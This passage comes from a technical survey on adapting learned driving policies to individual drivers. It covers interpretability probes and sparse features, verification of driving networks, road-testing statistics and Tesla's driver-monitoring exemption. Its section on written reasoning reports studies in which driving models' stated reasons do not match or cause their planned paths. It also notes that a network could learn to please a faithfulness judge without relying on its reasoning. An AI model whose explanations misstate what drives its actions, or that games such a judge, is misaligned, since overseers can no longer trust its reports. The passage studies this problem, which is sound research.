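The level of automation can also depend on a model of the driver. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, started with a detailed simulation of how a person perceives, decides and acts when following another car. They reduced it to a small model with 13 states and 52 transitions between them. A controller looks one or two steps ahead and does one of three things:

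- It accepts the driver's acceleration if there is no hazard.
- It gives a hint if the time headway or the time to collision is getting short.
- It overrides the driver and brakes if either falls below a critical value.

A model-checking program then searched for a strategy that prevents a collision whatever the small model of the driver does. This is a stronger result than successful test runs, but it holds only as far as the model matches the person. The detailed simulation includes a reaction delay, so a researcher could enter a slower one. However, the team added the timing to the small model by hand and tested the method on only one simulated driver in a single lane.

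None of these systems changes the path that a learned driving policy plans. Adapting the car's behaviour without changing the network is practical because the network needs no retraining and earlier tests of it still apply.

But a warning cannot restore stopping distance the car has already used. In the obstacle example, the slower driver would have to respond 0.63 seconds sooner to stop in time. In the meta-analysis, a takeover request shortened the average response by 0.58 seconds, so she would still hit the obstacle, though at only about 4 metres per second. And if the car can detect the obstacle reliably enough to warn her, it could also start braking. To protect her from hazards it fails to detect, the car has to slow down or leave a longer gap beforehand, which means changing the plan.

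### Tesla's request to ignore the driver's state

Tesla, by contrast, has asked European regulators for five exemptions from UN Regulation 171 for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The third would let the car begin a manoeuvre of its own, such as a lane change, whatever state the monitoring system had detected in the driver, even if it had just warned them for being disengaged.

There is a reasonable argument for letting the car change lanes while its driver is looking away. A car that waits for its driver to look up could end up in a worse position, for example if its lane is about to end. If the network changes lanes more safely than people do, blocking lane changes whenever the driver looks away might cause more crashes than it prevents. Tesla reports 8 minor collisions in 163 million motorway lane changes with the system, compared with 528 in 106 million manual ones.

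The main evidence about drivers comes from North America, where the system made 513 million lane changes between 6 October and 5 December 2025. Tesla reports that drivers received a monitoring warning in the seven seconds before 2.5 per cent of these lane changes, and a request to look at the road in the seven seconds before 0.6 per cent. Tesla concludes that drivers remain highly attentive.

That small percentage amounts to about 13 million lane changes in two months, or more than 200,000 a day. The exemption concerns these lane changes, but the published figures do not report their collisions or successful takeovers separately. Their collision rate could be much higher than the low overall rate. The rarity of warnings also weakens the case for the exemption, since a rule that delayed one lane change in 40 would have little effect on most drivers.

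Drivers who received no warning may still have been inattentive, because the monitoring system warns only when its set conditions are met. A stricter system would have produced a higher percentage from the same drivers. The figures come from the North American version of the monitoring, so they may not apply in Europe.

Tesla's European evidence records where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in its engineering vehicles. With the system driving, they made at least one relevant check before 92.4 per cent of changes to the left and 91.8 per cent to the right, compared with 90.7 and 81.4 per cent in manual driving. A glance at the car's screen counted as a check, and a glance does not show that the driver could have stopped a bad lane change. Engineering drivers are also not typical customers, though Tesla says it submitted a separate document with consistent results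 from people who were not trained safety drivers.

Tesla also reports that its monitoring detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles on North American motorways with the system on, compared with 1.34 in manual driving. The company acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not account for time of day, weather or traffic density. If people use the system less at night, for instance, some of the difference could come from the time of day.

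All this evidence comes from Tesla, and none of it measures how quickly or how well the drivers could have taken over. Yet the same submission lists the driver's ability to take control as one reason the system is safe overall. The exemption would let a manoeuvre begin just when the monitoring system had given reason to doubt that ability.

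## What interpretability methods show about a driving network

An engineer adapting a driving network to a slow-reacting driver would like to find the part that sets the following distance and change only that. Interpretability methods are meant to connect what a network computes with something a person can recognise, such as a pedestrian or the car in front. Their output is a coloured picture, a number or a sentence, and any of these can look right but misidentify the cause of the network's behaviour.

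An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output. The best test is to change the supposed cause and leave everything else alone. If a network slows the car because of a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the image should raise the planned speed, and removing a litter bin of the same size should not.

### Heat maps and attention

A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another kind starts with the output and shares it out backwards through the network, layer by layer:

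- relevance of a unit = (its contribution / all contributions) × relevance to be shared out

If the relevance to share is 8 and two units contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The calculation continues until it reaches the pixels.

Attention maps take less work to produce. Many networks divide an image into patches and take a weighted average of the information in them, and an engineer can display the weights as an attention map. A high weight shows that a patch contributed to the average, but later layers may not have used the patch's information.

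Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, made backward relevance maps for a planner called GTRS and warn that they can mislead. A unit may respond to the lighting, weather or layout of the whole scene, none of which has a particular place in the image, or to the car's own speed, which is not in the image at all. The structure of GTRS's image-processing layers also tends to produce high relevance in the centre of the image, where the car in front often appears, so a map could highlight that car only because of its position.

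An engineer can check a map by covering the highlighted region and, separately, another region of the same size. Oh and Lee used a test of this kind and found that hiding the cause of an accident affected decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant object.

Removing the rear camera's images can show whether a planner uses them, which a map of the front view cannot. When Motzkus and Bernhard did this with another planner, iPad, its activations (the numbers its units compute for a given scene) did not change. They suspect that the training data did not require the network to use the rear view, and that other planners trained on the same data may also ignore it.

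### Intermediate outputs and named quantities

Detected objects and predicted paths are easier to read than a heat map. They come from extra output layers that engineers train on labelled examples. A correct detection may have almost no effect on the plan, so engineers can test its effect by altering it inside the network, for instance by deleting a detected cyclist, and checking whether the planned path changes.

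GTRS instead produces scores as its intermediate output. It scores each candidate path separately on qualities such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, and uses these scores to choose a path. An engineer can therefore see which score made one path beat another, but not why the network gave that score. For example, the traffic-light score is at its maximum when there is no traffic light in the scene, so a high value may only mean that the network found no sign of a violation. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future planners should score violations directly, which would let an engineer trace a high score back to evidence of a violation in the image.

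A stricter design, called a concept bottleneck, computes the plan only from quantities that people have named. Engineers can change one of these quantities, such as the gap ahead from 40 to 20 metres, and watch how the plan responds. Guan and colleagues describe an early, related approach, DeepDriving, which predicted affordances instead of a steering command. Affordances are properties of the scene that bear directly on driving, such as the distance to the car in front.

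This is a good argument for designing a network to be explainable instead of trying to explain it afterwards. But a number's label does not guarantee its meaning. The estimated gap might come out slightly shorter near traffic lights, for example, and the planner could learn to rely on the difference. Anything missing from the list, such as a police officer waving traffic through, cannot affect the plan properly. Engineers could add an unlabelled channel for everything else, but the plan might then depend mainly on that channel.

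Such a design would help only partly with a slow-reacting driver, because the named quantity is the actual gap. The planner's target gap is still somewhere in the weights that turn the named quantities into a path.

### Probes

A probe is a small, separate model that predicts a fact about a scene from a network's activations. To train one, an engineer records the activations for many scenes and labels each scene with the correct answer. If the probe also predicts correctly on new scenes, the activations contain that information.

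*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* reports that Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, which writes a sentence of reasoning and then plans a path, can represent an obstacle internally without avoiding it. The test used pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. Given one scene of each kind, a probe would score the one with the obstacle higher 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet 58 per cent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, and every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced such paths. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late.

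The network also failed when it could replan as it approached an obstacle. When the researchers placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructions of real drives, frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. At the relevant moments, the car could still have stopped by braking gently, at no more than 1.4 m/s².

The probe alone could not show whether the network was unable to produce a path that braked in time, or whether the information it held about the obstacle had too little influence on the path. To find out, the researchers intervened at each of the small steps in which Alpamayo-1.5 refines random numbers into a path. They pushed the path towards stopping short of the obstacle, without changing any weights. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58 to 14.5 per cent. All the remaining failures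 were at 8 metres, where some obstacles left no room to stop. In a closed-loop test where a car ahead stopped and the network had to brake, collisions fell from 13 in 24 runs to none.

The network could therefore produce safe braking, but the information it had encoded had too little effect on the path it planned. The researchers then replaced the exact position with an estimate read from the network's own activations. At simulated sites new to the network, this estimate reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65 to 11.7 per cent, while the exact position reduced it to 6 per cent.

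The calculation includes a fixed safety buffer in metres, which an engineer could in principle lengthen for a particular driver. However, a longer buffer would not apply to obstacles the system misses.

Probes also depend on the scenes used to train them. The probe trained on one simulator could no longer distinguish scenes with the hazard from scenes without it when given images from another simulator. Retraining it on the new images helped, but it still distinguished vehicles from empty road better than stopped cars from moving ones, which is the difference that matters for braking.

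### Sparse features

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations *x* from a dictionary *D* of patterns:

- *x* ≈ *Dz*, with most entries of *z* equal to zero

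Each entry of *z* is the strength of one pattern, called a feature. Only a few features are active at a time, so each is more likely to have a single meaning. An engineer names a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, applied an autoencoder to a planner with one front camera. The autoencoder had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The groups identified the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but the command was one of the planner's inputs, so this mainly confirms that the autoencoder preserved it.

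The researchers also measured how much the features depended on the camera image. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with three route commands and two histories of the car's motion. The image, alone or in combination with the other inputs, accounted for only a third of the variation in the features. That share depends on the commands and histories they chose, but the result fits the earlier evidence that learned planners rely heavily on the car's own recent motion.

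They then edited the images, turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features responded. Separately, they increased each feature by hand and measured the planned braking. If a feature links a red light to braking, it should respond to the edit, and increasing it should cause braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edit accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. Poor edits may explain some of the mismatch. In one scene, the editing program deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

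Changing a feature by hand to alter behaviour is called steering, in a sense unrelated to the steering wheel. Steering with Gagvani and colleagues' best braking feature increased planned braking in all 64 test scenes. Braking accounted for 71.5 per cent of the feature's total effect on six measures of the plan. The feature is one of a group active in fast, straight driving, so an engineer who named it after those scenes would probably not have guessed its effect on braking.

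Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder on GTRS and steered it by switching features off. They chose one feature that seemed to harm several scores and two others closely related to it. The effects on the actual driving scores, where higher is better, were as follows:

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
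| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder had lowered the planner's overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the gain over the original planner is smaller than the gain in the table. Motzkus and Bernhard also did not compare the result with the effect of switching off three other features. Still, an improvement of this size without retraining suggests they had found something harmful in the network.

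### Following distance, caution and response delay

Neither of these studies reports a feature that controls only following distance, only caution or only response delay. Each group believed it was the first to analyse an end-to-end driving network in this way, so researchers have had little time to find one.

The closest candidates for a following-distance feature are in GTRS, where Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a car ahead. These features vary in how sensitive they are to that car's distance, type and colour, but they influence all the planner's scores, including the one for traffic lights. The researchers think the network has learned that a close car in front often means a junction or a red light. Changing such a feature to lengthen the gap could therefore also change how the car approaches traffic lights.

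The three features that were switched off are the closest thing to a caution setting. Without them, the car chose more moderate paths and made less progress. It also stayed on the drivable area more often, which was the largest change in any measure. Switching them off to give a driver a calmer car would therefore also change its lane keeping.

Gagvani and colleagues' braking feature is no better as a setting for response delay, partly because they measured its effect on planned braking averaged over five seconds. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² from the start and one that waits three seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² both average 2 m/s². The average therefore can't be used to determine whether the feature makes the car brake earlier, harder or for longer.

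A convincing result would need a closed-loop test. Suppose an engineer adjusts a feature to raise the time headway from 1 to 1.5 seconds. The gap should then grow from 30 to 45 metres at 30 metres per second, and from 15 to 22.5 metres at 15 metres per second. The car's position in its lane and its response to pedestrians should stay the same. To test response delay, the engineer would make a hazard appear suddenly, time the start of braking, and check that the car then brakes no harder than before. Gagvani and colleagues tested only single plans for recorded scenes, so they could not have seen either result.

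### Written reasoning

Vision-language-action models, including the Alpamayo series, take in images and text, and many write a reason before they plan a path. For example, a model might write "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". This kind of explanation is the easiest to read and probably the easiest to trust too much. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the text and the path both come from the same visual information, and the path doesn't depend on the text. One motive is speed, since writing long reasoning takes too much time for driving. In the obstacle tests, Alpamayo-1.5 needed 2.3 seconds for each new plan.

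Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models whose design does let the reasoning reach the planner. They kept the images the same and replaced the model's text before it planned. A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so they also gave it a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted that effect:

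- effect of meaning = change in path with edited text − change in path with paraphrase

The first two columns of figures below give this effect as an average distance in metres between paths. The last column gives the change in the path when the cameras were blank.

| Model | Text deleted | Different decision written in | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
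| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes. Changing the decision stated in its text affected ORION's path no more than paraphrasing the text did, although deleting the text did change the path. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to the text's meaning, but changing that meaning moved the path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

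A small response to false text is not necessarily a fault, because the cameras still showed the original scene and swerving because of one wrong sentence would be dangerous. But if the path stays much the same regardless of the text, engineers should not treat the text as the cause of the path.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's text described going left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. The measure may misjudge small movements, because a car that edges left in its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. Even so, paths described as going left should generally end further left than the others, but for Alpamayo-1.5 the typical end points differed by only one centimetre.

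AutoVLA's text therefore agrees well with its path, but the text's meaning has little influence on the path. A text and a path can agree because both follow from the same route instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's text agrees poorly with its path, but its meaning influences the path more. A test that only measures agreement would still rate AutoVLA as the more faithful model.

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that a model's text had given as the reason. The text from all three models stopped mentioning the object, so it did respond to the images. The path did not always change when the text did. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left, but its path stayed almost the same.

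*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* describes a similar gap in braking. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways 8 metres ahead of the car, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's texts that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Another model, Senna, often described a stopped vehicle correctly but selected slowing or stopping in 12 per cent of scenes whether or not the vehicle was there.

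At least one test found that the text has more influence. VLADriveBench, as summarised in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's only accompanies them. This fits Manalu and colleagues' ranking of the two models. It is harder to reconcile with *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, where swapping Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning changed its planned progress along the road less than any other change tested on the planner's inputs. The results may differ because the reasoning has a real effect that is small compared with that of the cameras and the car's own motion, and because the studies edited the text in different ways.

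A model can also plan well and write fluent reasons while making little use of its cameras. Manalu and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and others, who trained driving models with and without images, written reasoning and background information supplied as text. Planning could remain strong without the images or the reasoning, but it got worse without the background text. Song and others concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning rather than a step in it.

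*CausalDriveBench* asked models directly which objects mattered. It separates objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that might soon affect it, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and those that are merely visible. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of 7,285 questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for altered versions of the scenes. The comparison included only ten driving models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship, but it does not support using a model's answers to predict its driving.

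### Training the text and the path to agree

One source of the problem is the training text. People or language models that explain a recorded drive afterwards can only guess why the driver acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) replaces the human driver with a rule-based planner, whose program records which constraints and safety checks led to each path. The researchers turn that record into sentences and train a network on the sentences and the path together. The sentences therefore give the planner's actual reasons. The network could still learn to produce both without basing the path on the reasons, so it needs the same editing tests as any other model.

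Reinforcement learning can reward agreement directly. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the reward gives equal weight to a path close to the recorded one, reasoning in the required format, and a good rating from a separate network trained to judge faithfulness. The researchers compare this reward with four others, including one that edits the reasoning during training. A learned judge makes the method practical on a large scale, but a driving network might learn to write text that the judge rates highly without relying on that text any more than before.

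The two Alpamayo models offer a rough test of what further training can do. According to Manalu and colleagues, they share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after learning to imitate examples. All three ways of changing the decision in the text clearly changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, by 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For Alpamayo-R1, only one had a similar effect, and the other two reached about 3 per cent or less on the same scale. But the path matched the stated direction in 46 per cent of scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 49 per cent for Alpamayo-R1. The extra training seems to have made the text affect the path more without making the two agree more often.

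### Uses of partial insight

An incomplete explanation can still be useful for debugging. The unused rear camera and the link between a car ahead and the traffic-light score are specific faults that an engineer can try to repair. Gagvani and colleagues also used their autoencoder's sparse features to correct the planner's ranking of its own candidate paths, which reduced its average error by 3.4 per cent. The same correction using raw activations reduced the error by 2.7 per cent, so most of the benefit did not depend on features a person could interpret.

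Crash investigators could use the same tools if they had the recorded sensor data and the exact version of the network. They could replay the last few seconds, use a probe to check whether the network's activations represented the obstacle, and then change one input at a time. If the obstacle was missing from the activations, the repair would probably start with the image-processing layers. If it was present but the plan did not account for it, better detection would not help. A sentence the network generated just before the crash could suggest what to investigate, but it would be weak evidence of the cause.

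Predicting what a network will do in an unfamiliar scene is much harder. Engineers name a feature after the scenes that activate it in one dataset, but it may respond to something else in other scenes. The scenes that matter most may also be almost absent from the data. Researchers testing Alpamayo-1.5 with obstacles found only a handful of frames in nuScenes in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, because human drivers usually avoid that position. A feature labeled "following distance" could pass every check on such recordings and still respond differently when the car has to brake for an obstacle.

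## Verifying a learned policy, and verifying it again after a change

An engineer may be able to show that a network will brake when it should without being able to explain why it does. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, and tests on the road or in a simulator can measure how often the car fails. Both kinds of evidence apply to one set of weights, so an engineer who adapts the policy to a driver has to work out how much of the evidence still holds.

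### What a verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and tries to prove that

- for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

Unlike a test, verification covers inputs nobody has tried. The leading method, bound propagation, starts with a range of inputs and calculates a range for the outputs of each layer in turn. For example, if a unit computes 2*p* − *q* from two pixels, with *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *q* between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier uses this range to calculate the next layer's, and continues until it has a range for the steering or braking command. If that range is inside *Y*, the proof is complete.

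The calculated range includes every possible value, but it can be too wide. If a later unit computes *p* − *p*, the result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each term gets −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers track some of the relationships between values and split the input set into smaller pieces, which takes longer. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or no answer in the time allowed.

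Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven of these programs. The largest network in the competition classified photographs and had 138 million parameters, and the properties to be verified allowed small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. One set of problems used two image classifiers that were vision transformers, a type of network common in recent driving systems. Their designers kept them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to make verification easier. Driving models that write out their reasoning typically have billions of parameters.

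The competition also produced counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof with very little margin might therefore not hold on the chip in a car.

### A pedestrian as a set of pixels

Nobody can write down the set of inputs that a verifier would need to check the property "the car brakes for any pedestrian ahead". The set would have to contain every possible image of a pedestrian in the car's path, in any clothes, light or weather, and no other images. An engineer with an exact rule for which pixel values show a pedestrian could use that rule as the detector and would have little need for a network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the objects that people write requirements about and the numbers that a network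 receives.

The usual way around this is to start with one image and let every pixel vary slightly. This can show that a little sensor noise will not change the decision, but it does not cover the change from day to night. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a range of pixel values wide enough to include the night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce.

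They instead took pairs of images from the same positions in the CARLA simulator, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

- image = clear image + *s* × (disturbed image − clear image), with *s* from 0 to 1

The verifier then has to consider only one unknown number at each position. Ghalan and colleagues applied this to four small steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 units, in a car travelling at a constant 20 mph. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane. To turn this into a steering limit, they used the formula

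- sideways drift = speed² × time² × steering error / (2 × wheelbase)

with the error in radians. An error of 0.84 degrees that lasts 1.85 seconds uses up all the spare room. The verifier calculated how far the disturbance could shift the average steering along the route, and the researchers compared that with the limit.

On a simulated highway, the verifier's verdicts matched the closed-loop drives in all six cases with a disturbance. This agreement is limited evidence, because the researchers had set the 1.85 seconds by observing when cars began to leave their lane on the same highway. On a second road, the verdicts matched in four of six cases. In the other two, the car drove safely but the verifier did not certify it, because the calculation allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change from one position to the next.

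Ghalan and colleagues also believe they found failures between the test cases. On the second road, a network trained only in clear conditions had a calculated steering shift of 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 1.01 times the limit at 41 per cent strength. But the car had left its lane in full fog, where the calculation predicted a pass, so the result at 41 per cent does not explain the failure. A 41 per cent blend of two images also may not look like thin fog.

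### Proving that a car will stop

The most complete recent result for a camera-based driving controller comes from *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which studies emergency braking in a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network uses a camera image of only 32 by 32 pixels to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another decides 20 times a second how hard to brake.

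A third network replaces the camera and generates the image for a given distance. In the colour version, the image also depends on the sun's height. People can easily specify a range of distances, speeds and sun heights, and the verifier traces that range through the generated images to the brakes.

The researchers divided the possible starting conditions, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program first simulates thousands of random starts and looks for a collision. If it finds none, it calculates which distances and speeds the car could reach. It can also work backwards from a collision to find every earlier state that could lead to one. If the car cannot reach any of those states, the cell is safe.

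| Version | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The best earlier method had left 38 per cent of the grey version undecided. Nearly all the undecided colour cells were ones the program had not yet analysed, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that analysing the whole colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor).

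Many cells have a collision, but most of these collisions are not due to a fault in the network. The simulated car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In about 32 per cent of the starting conditions, no controller could stop in time.

The proof applies to the generated images, which are not guaranteed to match what a real camera would record. The researchers trained the colour image generator on simulated frames from one town, with one obstacle and no pedestrians. For the colour version, they also had to replace the benchmark's distance-estimating network because its attention layers take a lot of computation to verify. The replacement's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original, but in about 10 GPU-hours the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and only 10 with the original. A manufacturer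 may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

An engineer could extend this kind of proof to the human backup, though the researchers did not. The verifier would have to show that the obstacle is always further away than the driver's stopping distance, including the distance the car travels while the driver reacts. The driver could then still stop the car if the network failed at any point on the approach. This is one of the few places where a measured reaction time could be used directly to assure a learned policy, because the requirement concerns only distance and speed.

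### Counting miles without a death

Road testing needs no description of the inputs, because the road supplies them. Let *r* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is

- (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If the car completes those miles without a death, a high value of *r* becomes implausible. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *r* at which such a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

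- e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

RAND, an American research organisation, used the death rate for human drivers as its benchmark. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to this rate gives the 275 million miles that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from RAND's study. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles by the same calculation.

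Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a car matches the human rate. Showing that it is better than human drivers takes many more miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND put the requirement at 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate, but RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation that the paper considers inaccurate when there are so few crashes.

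A large manufacturer can collect these miles quickly once it has customers. A million cars that each drove 30 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in about nine days. But the manufacturer would get this evidence only after release, and in supervised driving it would reflect the performance of the car and its driver together. The record stays clean when an alert driver corrects the network, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a driver who takes a second longer to react.

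The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. If the manufacturer changes the weights after 200 million miles, the old policy drove those miles, and someone has to argue that they are still evidence about the new one.

### What simulated scenarios add

Most road miles are uneventful, so simulation can save time by running only the dangerous moments. Suppose a car in front brakes hard once every 100,000 miles, and that every failure to respond kills one person. To keep deaths from this cause below 1.09 per 100 million miles, the policy must fail in less than 0.109 per cent of these events. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 2,750 simulated runs without a failure, instead of 275 million miles on the road.

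The saving depends on the assumptions that the simulator is realistic, that hard braking happens once every 100,000 miles, and that the simulated cases vary as much as real ones. The result also covers only one cause of death. The test misses failures in scenarios that nobody has thought of, however often those scenarios happen on the road.

Public benchmarks are much smaller than this. The closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interaction. Completing all of them would show only that a policy fails less than about 1.4 per cent of the time on routes like these. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists Bench2Drive results for 15 research systems, the best of which completed 71.4 per cent of the routes without an infraction.

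### Why matching a recording is weak evidence

Open-loop tests are easier to run because they only compare the policy's planned path with a recorded human drive. If the planned path drifts 20 centimetres to the left, the next frame still comes from the human's position, so the policy never has to recover from its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested how well a system's average distance from the human path predicts its closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive. Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score and 0 would mean no relationship. With only seven systems, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The seven pairs of values they list give a weaker correlation, about −0.14.

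| System | Average distance from human path | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 52.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 39.4 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 65.9 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 23.6 |

UniAD came closest to the human path but had the second-lowest driving score of the seven systems. Comparison with recordings can still expose a very poor policy. TCP strayed furthest from the human path and had the lowest driving score. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five systems and also found that the one with the largest open-loop error drove worst.

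A better open-loop score checks whether a car following the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. NAVSIM calculates such a score, and across eight systems its rank correlation with Bench2Drive's closed-loop score was 0.90. However, SafeDrive, which was best at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, came third on NAVSIM and only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it lost points on Bench2Drive for driving too slowly. Progress correlated more strongly with the closed-loop score (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45). The closed-loop score therefore partly measures progress, and a high correlation with it does not mean that NAVSIM predicts crashes.

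Open-loop tests may be more useful for comparing versions of one network. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as training increased within a single family of networks. Yet a manufacturer that checked personal versions against recordings alone could miss damage done by updates, as such comparisons sometimes did in *ContinualDrive*. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for refining trained policies, also treats open-loop scores as only an auxiliary indicator.

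### Removing one behaviour

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving software could roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph. This was a coded feature that operated only if every approach to the junction had a stop sign, the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and the car had detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature in a software update.

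A learned policy might roll through stop signs because the drivers in its recordings did. With no separate feature to disable, engineers could retrain the network without those recordings, with more examples of full stops, or with a reward that penalises rolling. Each method changes weights that the policy probably also uses at other junctions, so the car might start making full stops at give-way lines or waiting too long before pulling out.

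Engineers also need different evidence that the behaviour has gone from a learned policy than from a coded feature. They can check that coded software never reaches the rolling-stop instructions and search for anything else that depends on them, but they have to test a learned policy by counting how often the car makes rolling stops. By the 3/*n* rule, if it makes none at 3,000 stop signs, they can be 95 per cent confident that it rolls through fewer than 1 in 1,000, provided the 3,000 junctions are typical. A separate rule that forces the car to stop would avoid the retraining, but it would leave the tendency in the network.

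### Finding what an update broke

A regression is a failure that an update introduces in something that worked before. The clearest published measurements are in *ContinualDrive*. Comparing only the totals there would have missed more than a third of one planner's regressions, because newly passed targets offset them. Evidence from customers' cars is mostly anecdotal, such as owners' complaints that Tesla's Standard profile had become too fast.

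A regression test for a driving policy has to compare the old and new versions scenario by scenario. Closed-loop results vary between runs of the same policy, so engineers should run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance. If 10 results in 1,000 differ between two runs of the old policy and 40 differ after an update, the update probably caused most of the changes, and engineers can look for what those 40 scenarios have in common.

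Engineers still need to run this test after editing a network without retraining it. For example, when Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features in GTRS, the car drove more safely but made less progress. Engineers can also reuse a network's design and training method, but they have to test each new network they train. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks for their second road, using two sizes and eight random starting points, and none passed a driving test that was stricter than the one the original network had faced.

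### Five profiles or a network for each owner

Suppose a manufacturer offers five driver profiles, or fine-tunes a separate trajectory head for each of 100,000 owners, as Dong and colleagues did for the participants in Person2Drive. In both cases it freezes the part of the network that interprets the images. If it carried over nothing except the evidence about that frozen part and the test equipment, the cost would be as follows, using the 1,043 GPU-hours of the grey braking proof:

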